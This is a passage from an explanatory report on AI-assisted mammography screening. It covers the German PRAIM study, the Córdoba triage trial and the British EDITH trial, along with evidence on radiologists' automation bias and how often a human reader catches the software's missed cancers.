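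The same report shows that much of the programme's trouble arose outside the reading room. Across Denmark, the share of women invited again within two years, give or take three months, fell from 92.5% in the sixth round to 64.1% in the seventh, against a target of 95%. The share who received their result within ten working days fell from 86.5% to 71.6%. The steering group blamed these delays on a shortage of resources. AI can shorten the wait for a result if radiologists are the bottleneck, but it cannot take the mammograms, which takes a radiographer six to ten minutes per woman.

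## The PRAIM study in Germany: AI alongside two readers

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists read every mammogram, whether or not they used AI. The study therefore did not reduce the number of readings or test what happens when one human reads alone. It is indirectly relevant to that question because radiologists often knew the AI's assessment of a mammogram before they read it, which gives some evidence of how this knowledge affects them. The researchers also used the data to simulate a programme in which nobody reads the mammograms that the software classifies as normal.

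Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites read the mammograms of 463,094 women aged 50 to 69, taken on X-ray machines from five manufacturers. Eisemann and colleagues left out 1,276 women with a cancelled examination or no recorded outcome and analysed the other 461,818. They excluded no type of machine, radiologist or patient, so conditions were closer to routine screening than at the single reading unit in Malmö or the one hospital in Stockholm. But the radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination, instead of women being assigned to it at random, and the way they chose makes the results hard to interpret.

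### The "normal" tag and the safety net

The software, Vara MG, comes from the Berlin company Vara. It gives each examination a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using earlier mammograms if available. It has two functions, each with its own model.

The first model, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, picks out clearly unsuspicious examinations, about 60% of the total. The software tags these as "normal" in the worklist, so radiologists see the AI's classification before they open the images. The second model, tuned to avoid false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. For these, the software shows a safety-net alert only after a radiologist has called the mammogram normal, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, get neither a tag nor an alert.

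Eisemann and colleagues expected the late alert, which can only encourage a recall, to limit automation bias because the radiologist has already formed an opinion by then. They acknowledge that the tag, which can only discourage a recall, may instead exploit automation bias and so could make radiologists less likely to recall women unnecessarily.

Radiologists could see the tags and alerts only in Vara's own viewer, the program that displays the images. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in that viewer. Both readers did so for 107,769 women and only one did for 152,970. The control group consisted of the 201,079 women for whom neither reader did. The software scored the control group's mammograms too, so mammograms with the same tag can be compared across the two groups.

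### Adjusted and unadjusted results

The researchers published raw results and results adjusted for differences between the groups. Rates are per 1,000 women, and the last column gives the adjusted difference with its confidence interval.

| | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7 to +30.8) |
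| Invasive cancers | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3 to +21.3) |
| DCIS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6 to +116.8) |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) |

After adjustment, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women screened than those reading without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The non-inferiority margins allowed detection to be up to 10% lower and recalls up to 10% higher, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior on both measures. Its higher detection rate was also statistically significant. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without it.

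More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. Among invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found more slow-growing grade 1 tumours (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000) but fewer fast-growing grade 3 ones (0.6 against 0.8). AI cannot change a tumour's grade, so the shortfall in grade 3 cancers must come from chance, remaining differences between the groups, gaps in the records (the AI group had more tumours with no recorded grade) or grade 3 cancers that radiologists using AI missed.

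### How radiologists chose when to use AI

Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer, which could show them one after another for fast reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, a feature that helps with difficult cases. Marks that two radiologists had made in different viewers were also awkward to display at the consensus meeting, so a reader who expected a discussion had reason to use the same viewer as colleagues.

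Eisemann and colleagues call this the reading behaviour bias. Because of it, 59.4% of the AI group's mammograms had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. Nearly all cancers are in mammograms without the tag, so the radiologists' habit moved cancers into the control group and made AI look worse than it was. The habit also means that some readers in the control group had seen the AI's assessment in the worklist before they switched. If a missing tag made them look more carefully, the control group also benefited a little from the AI.

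Byng, Eisemann and colleagues (2023), in *The PRAIM study*, originally planned to subtract each site's detection rate over the previous five years from its rate during the study. This would have removed lasting differences between sites, but not differences that arose when a radiologist sorted one day's worklist into two piles. The researchers learned of this habit during data collection, from feedback sessions with radiologists and Vara, and changed the analysis.

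### What the weighting does

The new analysis first estimates each examination's propensity score, the probability that at least one reader would use the AI viewer for it. The estimate is based on which radiologists read the examination and whether it had a "normal" tag. The analysis then weights each examination by the probability that it would have been in the other group.

PRAIM applied overlap weighting to 547 combinations of readers so that the examinations read with and without AI had the same mix of readers and tags. Suppose a pair of radiologists read 1,000 tagged mammograms, 900 with AI and 100 without. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 100 a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 90. If the same pair used AI for 300 of 1,000 untagged mammograms, the weights would be 0.7 with AI and 0.3 without, and both groups would total 210. Examinations by a pair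 that always or never used AI get zero weight because they allow no comparison.

The published counts allow a rough check on the tag's part in the correction, again with rates per 1,000 women.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, tagged as normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers, not tagged | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Recalls, tagged as normal | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Recalls, not tagged | 91.6 | 69.9 |

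If both groups had the same mix of tagged and untagged mammograms as the whole study, the detection rates would be about 6.9 with AI and 5.6 without, a gain of 23%. Also adjusting for who read the mammograms reduces the gain to 17.6%. Without weighting, the gain was 7.7%, with an approximate confidence interval from 0 to 16%. The finding that detection was no worse with AI therefore holds without the weighting, but the size of the gain depends heavily on it.

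The result for recalls is less certain. Before adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher, which would have failed the non-inferiority test. Giving both groups the same mix of tags widens the gap, to about 47 recalls per 1,000 against 36. The adjustment for readers must therefore be what turns a large excess into a small reduction. This implies that the radiologists who used AI most were probably those who recalled more women anyway, which is believable because recall habits vary a lot. The claim that AI raised detection without raising recalls then depends on comparing radiologists with themselves. Pairs who used both viewers count most in that comparison, and pairs who read nearly everything with AI, as they would in a programme that had adopted it, count least.

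The researchers tested the correction in several ways. The estimated difference stayed at 17.6% when they also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist, and was 19.0% when they adjusted for individual radiologists instead of pairs. When they replaced the use of AI with a placebo intervention, the difference shrank to 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%), as it should if the correction works.

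These checks are reassuring about the bias the researchers knew of, but they can't rule out others. The tag has only two values, so the model treats an untagged mammogram with an obvious tumour the same as one with a faint shadow. A radiologist who spotted the tumour in Vara's viewer and then switched software for the consensus meeting would have moved a cancer to the control group, making the AI look worse. On the other hand, the software rated 3.7% of the AI group's untagged mammograms as highly suspicious, compared with 3.3% of the control group's. The AI group may therefore have had somewhat more cancers to find, unless the adjustment for readers corrects for this.

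The data and code are public, so other researchers can test the correction. Eisemann and Baltus (2024), in *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"*, also list the changes they made in three rounds of revision for the journal. One late change added a diagram of which factors influence which, used to justify the choice of adjustments.

### What happened to the alerts

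The safety net was the only part of the system that could point a radiologist to a specific spot. The numbers fall at each step:

| Step, AI group only | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

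In the other 1,726 examinations that the software rated highly suspicious, the radiologist had already flagged the mammogram and did not need the alert. There was about one alert for every 117 women, and one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. In Stockholm, where the threshold was much lower, only one in 99 of the mammograms flagged by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis.

The 204 cancers (142 invasive, 61 DCIS and one other) were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. This is probably too strong, because each alert corrected one reader, and the other, who read the same mammogram independently, would probably have found some of the cancers anyway.

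The alerts also don't fully explain the additional DCIS. The 61 cases amount to 0.23 per 1,000 women, less than half the adjusted excess of 0.6. Perhaps radiologists looked harder at mammograms without a "normal" tag, or the weighting exaggerates the difference.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half of those they saw. When the study appeared, nobody knew whether they had been right, so Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years. If most stay healthy, the radiologists spared them a recall, but many cancers at the marked spots would mean that the radiologists dismissed correct alerts, as their colleagues at the Stockholm consensus meetings may have done. In the control group, the software rated 3,140 mammograms highly suspicious, but radiologists saw no alerts for them. Later cancers among these women would show how often two radiologists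 without alerts had cleared a mammogram that the software would have flagged.

### Cancers among mammograms tagged as normal

The "normal" tag was very rarely wrong. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms that carried it, or one per 5,800. That is similar to the rate of one per 5,000 among mammograms with low scores in MASAI, though MASAI used different software.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did.

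Reduced attention could explain the gap. A radiologist who sees the tag knows that cancer is very unlikely, and reading many such mammograms quickly in a row may make it easier to overlook a cancer. This would be consistent with research on rare targets. The recall figures partly fit this explanation. Compared with the control group, the AI group had 31% more recalls among untagged mammograms but only 13% more among tagged ones, possibly because the tag made radiologists less likely to recall.

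But this evidence is far from proof. With so few cancers, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in 20. Assignment to the groups was not random, and radiologists who noticed something on a tagged mammogram may have switched viewers before submitting the report. That would have moved some cancers into the control group without anyone missing them. Vara also updated its models three times during the study, so the tag may not have been equally reliable in both groups. Finally, readers sent similar shares of tagged mammograms to consensus in the AI and control groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which does not suggest careless reading.

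Even if all 16 were real misses, they would be few compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts. They would matter more in a programme with only one radiologist, who would have no second reader to catch a cancer they missed after seeing the tag. In PRAIM, a second radiologist read the same mammograms, without the AI viewer for more than half the women in the AI group. Only data on interval cancers can establish whether the 16 were missed.

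### Reading times

Median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged mammograms, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those the software rated highly suspicious. Average times were much higher, at 39 seconds for tagged mammograms and 67 seconds for all others, because some examinations took far longer than most.

Tagged mammograms were 57% of the total but took only about 43% of the reading time. This does not show that AI saved work. The researchers could measure reading times only in Vara's viewer, so there is no comparison with the control group, and clearly normal mammograms are quicker to read even without a tag.

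### A simulation without readers for "normal" mammograms

After seeing the data, Eisemann and colleagues simulated a programme in which the software alone cleared the mammograms it tagged as normal. They counted all of these mammograms in the AI group as cleared, including those of the 20 women whose cancers radiologists had found. In the simulation, two radiologists still read all the other mammograms, with the safety net. The researchers compared the result with the real control group, using the same weighting as before.

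The number of readings fell by 56.7%. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15.0% fewer recalls and 19.4% fewer consensus meetings. Based on average reading times, the saving would be closer to 43% of reading hours, plus the time for the avoided meetings and recalls.

The higher detection reflects the AI group's original lead of 17.6%, slightly reduced by the 20 cancers lost in the simulation, and is not a benefit of removing the radiologists. Removing them does reduce false alarms. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with tagged mammograms, and 1,885 of them did not have cancer. A programme that stopped reading tagged mammograms would avoid 94 false alarms for each detected cancer it lost.

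The loss is small, at 1.2% of all cancers, but Germany screens 3 million women a year, according to Alexander Katalinic, the University of Lübeck epidemiologist who led the study, in Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study*. At that scale, the programme would miss about 230 cancers a year that radiologists now find, or about 370 at the control group's rate.

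The simulation counts a cancer as lost only if radiologists found it in the study, so the true loss is larger if the tag made them less attentive. It also assumes that they would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study, although cancer would be more than twice as common in their worklists. That might well make them better at spotting it, and perhaps also quicker to recall women. The comparison still depends on the weighting, especially for recalls. The simulated recall rate (32.6 per 1,000) includes the correction for reading habits, so a programme whose radiologists recall many women is unlikely to reach it.

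### From the simulation to replacing one reader

Katalinic told Science News that AI is "at least as good as a human reader" and that the study shows it is even better. But PRAIM compared pairs of radiologists who had AI support with pairs who did not, rather than comparing the AI with a human reader. In Inside Precision Medicine, he concluded more narrowly that AI could probably replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged as normal.

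That version has better support. If removing both radiologists from the tagged mammograms loses 20 known cancers, removing one should lose fewer, since the other would still catch some. PRAIM offers no evidence about having only one radiologist read the untagged mammograms, which contained 99% of the AI group's cancers, because two radiologists read all of them.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), another German study, directly examines replacing one reader with AI. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results until the consensus meeting. The software was Transpara, which was also used in MASAI. Of the 115 cancers found, the two radiologists flagged 105, and one radiologist plus AI would have flagged about 111, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing a reader would have raised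 consensus cases by about a third, from 1,403 to 1,848, and recalls from 689 to 704.

The types of cancer are less encouraging than the totals. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged resembled the slow-growing luminal A type. The AI missed 13 cancers, including four triple-negative ones, three of which had scores of 7 or lower. One of these was in a 65-year-old woman whose mammogram scored only 2, and just one of the two radiologists noticed the tumour. If the AI had replaced that radiologist, neither it nor the remaining radiologist would have flagged the cancer. These numbers are very small, and the average radiologist did only slightly better on the study's 12 triple-negative cancers.

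### The vendor's part, and the missing follow-up

Vara had a commercial interest in PRAIM and was closely involved in it. According to the University of Lübeck, the university hospital and the company ran the study jointly, with funding from industry partnerships. Vara says it initiated the study, and MedTech Dive reports that the company funded it. Stefan Bunk, Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer, is the paper's second author, and the company monitored the AI's predictions throughout. These ties do not invalidate the results, and the public data are a partial safeguard. But the researchers had to redesign their main analysis during the study, which makes independent reanalysis more valuable than usual.

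Vara credits PRAIM with making possible its European certification (a CE mark) for AI as an independent second reader, a role the study did not test. In September 2026, the company announced a CE mark for software that clears normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's main study had tested a different mode. PRAIM only simulated reading without radiologists. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous software "tomorrow".

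Data on interval cancers could settle several of the open questions, including those about the rejected alerts, the 16 missing cancers and the additional DCIS. The last women in the study were screened in February 2023, so their next invitations were due in early 2025. The university lists the project as having ended in April 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published any interval cancer results by December 2026.

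## Later trials in Spain and the United Kingdom

PRAIM only simulated a programme in which nobody reads the mammograms that the software classifies as normal. Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested that design on women as they came for screening, while two radiologists still read every mammogram as a safeguard. EDITH, a much larger British trial that began recruiting in November 2026, is testing more cautious designs in which at least one human reads every mammogram.

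### Córdoba: 20,000 mammograms cleared by software

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues at Reina Sofía University Hospital published their AITIC trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and 13,968 had three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis).

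The researchers applied two reading strategies to every examination. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently, without AI or a consensus meeting, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a copy of the trial's registration. In the AI strategy, Transpara version 1.7 scored the examination first. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

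| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancer detection rate per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The software cleared 19,917 examinations, or 63.6%. Every examination had either two readers or none, so the number of readings also fell by 63.6%.

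The researchers set a margin of 5%, in relative terms, for how much detection or recall could worsen. Detection rose by 15.2%, so the AI strategy was statistically better than double reading. Recalls rose by 14.8%, nearly three times the margin, so the strategy failed on that measure. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, incorrectly reported that recall was non-inferior.

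The published percentages imply about 1,500 recalls with the standard strategy and 1,720 with the AI strategy. The 220 or so extra recalls would take up a good part of the reading time saved. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading, the 39,834 readings avoided would have taken about 277 hours, while the extra assessments would take 220 hours at an hour each. At the MASAI researchers' slower pace of 50 readings an hour, the saving would be about 800 hours, and the extra assessments would take up just over a quarter of it.

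### The cancers that nobody would have seen

The Córdoba trial used a paired design, as the Stockholm trial had, and either strategy could lead to a recall. Ordinary double reading of the same images could therefore still find a cancer that the software had cleared. A randomised trial such as MASAI cannot show which women had cancers that the other method would have caught.

Both strategies found the same 174 cancers. The standard strategy found another 24 that the AI strategy missed, and the AI strategy found another 54 that the standard strategy missed. The software had scored 11 of the 24 at 7 or lower, so in a real programme no radiologist would have read those mammograms. The other 13 had higher scores, but two radiologists reading with AI support did not recall the women. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed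 with the company's software to 54 missed without it. The 11 leaves out the 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using the software, so the comparison should be 24 to 54.

The 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were all in examinations that radiologists read. The software's marks may have pointed to them. The radiologists may also have been more alert, since about one woman in 50 on their shortened list had cancer, compared with one in 125 of all the women. A programme could give radiologists the same support on high-scoring examinations and still have someone read the low-scoring ones.

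Ten of the 11 cancers had been flagged by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see. One reader picked at random from each pair would have found about six of the 11. In a programme of 100,000 women, a single reader would have to read some 63,600 low-scoring mammograms to find about 19 cancers. At the two reading speeds used above, this would take between 440 and 1,270 hours, or 23 to 66 hours per cancer. The estimate assumes that a reader who knows the score is low looks as carefully as one who doesn't, and the evidence on rare targets gives some reason to doubt that.

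### What it means for 100,000 women

Eleven cancers among 19,917 unread examinations is about one in 1,800, a considerably higher rate than the one in 5,000 for the same scores in MASAI or the one in 5,800 among mammograms tagged as normal in PRAIM. One reason may be that two radiologists in Córdoba read the examinations without knowing the score, whereas in MASAI a single radiologist read them knowing the score was low.

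The type of image seems to matter more. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. Allegretto gives the workload reduction as 62.1% for two-dimensional mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, so the software cleared roughly 10,800 two-dimensional and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations. That is one missed cancer per 5,400 unread two-dimensional mammograms, close to the Swedish and German rates, and one per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations. With only 11 cancers, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 30.

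The number of missed cancers in a programme depends on this rate and on the share of examinations left unread. If software clears 63,600 of 100,000 mammograms and one in 1,800 of those shows a cancer that two radiologists would have found, the programme misses 35 cancers. The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The last two rows come from *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, which used 99,489 stored examinations from the Norwegian programme.

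| Examinations left unread | Share of all | Unread examinations per missed cancer | Missed cancers per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, both kinds of image | 63.6% | 1,800 | 35 |
| Córdoba, two-dimensional | 62.1% | 5,400 | 12 |
| Córdoba, tomosynthesis | 65.5% | 1,000 | 64 |
| Norway, scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 3,400 | 21 |
| Norway, scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 3,700 | 15 |

The estimate of 35 is based on 11 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 63. The two-dimensional estimate is based on only two cancers. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that in a different study, of 30,724 stored Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations, AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the 11 unread cancers were 5.6% of those that standard reading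 found. The weaker tomosynthesis result in Córdoba may therefore be specific to one version of one product.

If 35 cancers were missed in 100,000 women, some would be found at the next screening two years later and others would surface as interval cancers. In the worst case, all 35 would surface as interval cancers, adding a fifth to the rate in MASAI's control group (176 per 100,000), the largest increase MASAI's margin allowed. This calculation ignores the cancers gained. At the trial's rates, the AI strategy would miss 77 cancers per 100,000 women that double reading finds and find 173 that double reading misses.

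Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on which cancers they are. According to OncoDaily, the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers. The only counts that fit these percentages are about 158 invasive and 40 in situ cancers with standard reading, and 174 and 54 with AI, so nearly half of the net gain of 30 was in situ. The AI strategy also found a larger share of low-grade, small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, so the trial raises the same question about overdiagnosis as the Danish results.

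Interval cancers can't answer it here, for the same reason as in Stockholm: no group of women depended on only one of the strategies.

Almost all of the increase in detection and recalls came from two-dimensional mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, perhaps because radiologists can already see most of what the software would show them when they have a three-dimensional image. On these results, a programme that uses tomosynthesis would cut its readings by two thirds without finding more cancers overall, and it would miss some that its radiologists now find.

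The trial took place at one hospital with one manufacturer's machines. Women had to sign a consent form, and the researchers excluded those with implants or symptoms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. The radiologists also knew that every examination would have an ordinary double reading, a reassurance they would not have in a programme without it. Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before anyone introduces the design, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. ScreenPoint Medical pointed out in March 2026 that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers this use of Transpara.

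### EDITH: two ways to do without the second reader

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 British screening centres, a figure that ministers and the press have rounded up to "nearly 700,000". Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick and Fiona Gilbert of the University of Cambridge lead it. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups of equal size, or about 220,000 women each:

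- In the control group, two human readers examine each mammogram without AI.
- In the reader replacement group, one human reads the mammogram first, and the AI then looks for cancers that he or she may have missed. The AI takes the place of the second reader for every woman.
- In the triage group, the AI reads first. One human reads the mammogram if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two do so if it is high. The readers know the AI's rating.

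Disagreements about recall go to arbitration by a third person or a panel. In the triage group, mammograms with a very high AI score go to arbitration whether or not there is a disagreement. In MASAI, the radiologists reading the images made the recall decision for the highest scores.

The *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (University of Warwick, 2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can hardly be true of most normal results in the two AI groups, because there is no disagreement to arbitrate when one reader and the AI both see nothing wrong. The May 2026 sheet also described the AI as being as accurate as a human expert. The university's *Information for the public*, updated in November, describes it only as accurate and adds that it is there to assist a human expert.

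The trial randomises clinic days, so all the women a centre screens on one day are in the same group. Each centre runs all three groups, using one AI product that the researchers assign to it at random. The trial uses several products, and near the end the researchers will run them on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine. This should help with a weakness of the Swedish, Danish and Spanish results, each of which is based on a single product.

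If the software cannot read a woman's mammograms, for instance because of implants, two people read them, but she remains in the analysis of her assigned group. The results will therefore include cases in which AI does not reduce the readers' work. Women can opt out, and the researchers will ask some of those who do for their reasons. When a centre joins, two people first read every mammogram for a short period and can also consult the AI, so that staff get used to it before it replaces one of the readers.

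### What EDITH will measure, and when

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. EDITH is testing for an improvement in detection, and its researchers consider one more cancer per 1,000 women meaningful because that was the gain in MASAI's first report. They will accept at most two more recalls per 1,000 women, a limit they set with patient representatives. MASAI's increase in recalls was about 1.5 per 1,000. The Córdoba strategy's increase of seven per 1,000 would far exceed the limit.

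Interval cancers were the main outcome in MASAI and are a secondary outcome in EDITH, but EDITH is large enough to provide useful evidence on them. It has four times as many women per group as MASAI, which would make the confidence interval about half as wide if interval cancers were equally common. Britain also screens every three years, which leaves more time for missed cancers to be diagnosed between screens. Randomising whole clinic days slightly reduces precision. The researchers will compare each AI group with the control group, and the registration does not include a direct test of reader replacement against triage.

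They will also record how long readers work at a stretch, how experienced they are and how results vary with the AI's threshold. These records may show whether readers in the triage group, who know the AI's rating in advance, behave differently from those in the replacement group.

The trial started later than planned. The Department of Health and Social Care announced it in February 2025 in *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start in April and use five AI products. The registration, from November 2025, moved the first enrolment to May 2026. Faisal (2026), in *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, reports that recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of the 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the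 trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will cost £10 million and last three years. The researchers have not announced a publication date. If recruitment takes the full three years, results on detection and recall cannot come before late 2029. The final analysis must wait until every woman has had her next screening or more than three years of follow-up, so interval cancer results are unlikely before late 2032. Norwegian researchers have registered a randomised trial, AIMS Norway, which compares AI-supported reading with double reading.

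## How often the remaining reader catches the AI's mistakes

In the Swedish and Danish programmes that now use AI, and in both AI groups of the British EDITH trial, at least one human still reads every mammogram. The human reader makes up for the software's errors only by finding cancers it missed, so if both miss the same cancers, they find no more together than either would alone, however good each is.

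### How far two readers' errors overlap

In Southern Denmark, Elhakim and colleagues counted 2,041 cancers, including those diagnosed within two years of a negative screen. The first reader had flagged 63.7% of them. If the second reader were equally good and the two readers' misses were independent, both would miss 13% of the cancers (36.3% of 36.3%). Together they would find about 87%, but double reading found 73.9%.

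*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* reports that the second readers were more accurate than the first, so assuming equal sensitivity understates the shortfall. A second reader with 70% sensitivity should have brought the pair's sensitivity to 89%. Arbitration explains a little of the shortfall, because arbitrators sometimes sided with the reader who had seen nothing suspicious. The first readers flagged 39 women who later had an interval cancer, but the programme recalled only 30 such women, so arbitrators overruled at least nine of those flags.

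The main reason is probably that some cancers are hard for anyone to see. The pair found about 74% of the cancers, which is what would happen if 24% were invisible to both readers and their misses on the other 76% were unrelated. The radiologists in Southern Denmark did not see each other's verdicts, so their errors could overlap this much without either influencing the other.

The cancers a radiologist misses seem to overlap less with the software's misses than with another radiologist's. The first reader missed 740 cancers, and the second reader caught at least 217 of them, or 29%. When researchers replaced the first reader with software set to the same sensitivity, the software also missed 740, but the second reader caught at least 263 of them, or 36%. This is the best argument for pairing a human with a machine, though the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit because the software's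 misses include many cancers that humans had already caught.

### When the reader can see the AI's output

All these figures come from radiologists who read without seeing the AI's output. Seeing it can make their errors overlap more with the AI's. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a radiologist in a busy session sees that the software has marked nothing, signs the mammogram off as normal without looking closely, and misses a small mass that the software also missed. The programme then records two readings, even though the radiologist did not check the mammogram independently.

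Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how readily radiologists follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

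| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

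The size of the drop is weak evidence about routine screening. Sánchez points out that the researchers invented the suggestions and told the radiologists that they came from a newly developed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust. Nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists rated the same mammograms without suggestions, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have included some that were difficult anyway. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring ratings can lead to the same recall decision.

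Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, so radiologists who can see a colleague's verdict, as in Skåne, may also be misled when that verdict is wrong.

The eye-tracking experiment in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to screening practice. Its 10 participants read for the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with real software from Lunit, which supplies the hospital in Stockholm. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had marked as suspicious.

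On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of the 14 unaided and only five or six with the AI. Remembering images from the first round should have helped readers in the second, so memory can't explain the fall. The readers' eyes also came to rest on the images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, which suggests a less thorough search.

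With AI, the readers did better on the normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram, on which the software had marked three spots. Six of the 10 readers wanted to recall the woman when reading unaided, but only two did with AI. The spots scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and a low score may reassure a reader more than the mark alarms them. Both results could also have arisen because the AI made readers less likely to recall women in general, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity without making them overlook unmarked areas in particular. Either way, readers would be more likely to miss a cancer that the software had missed.

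Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but made no difference to very experienced readers. The British mammography readers were also experienced, yet they missed cancers they had found without the software. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the radiologist Paola Clauser drew attention to this contrast in an editorial on the eye-tracking study.

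### When readers reject the AI's correct flags

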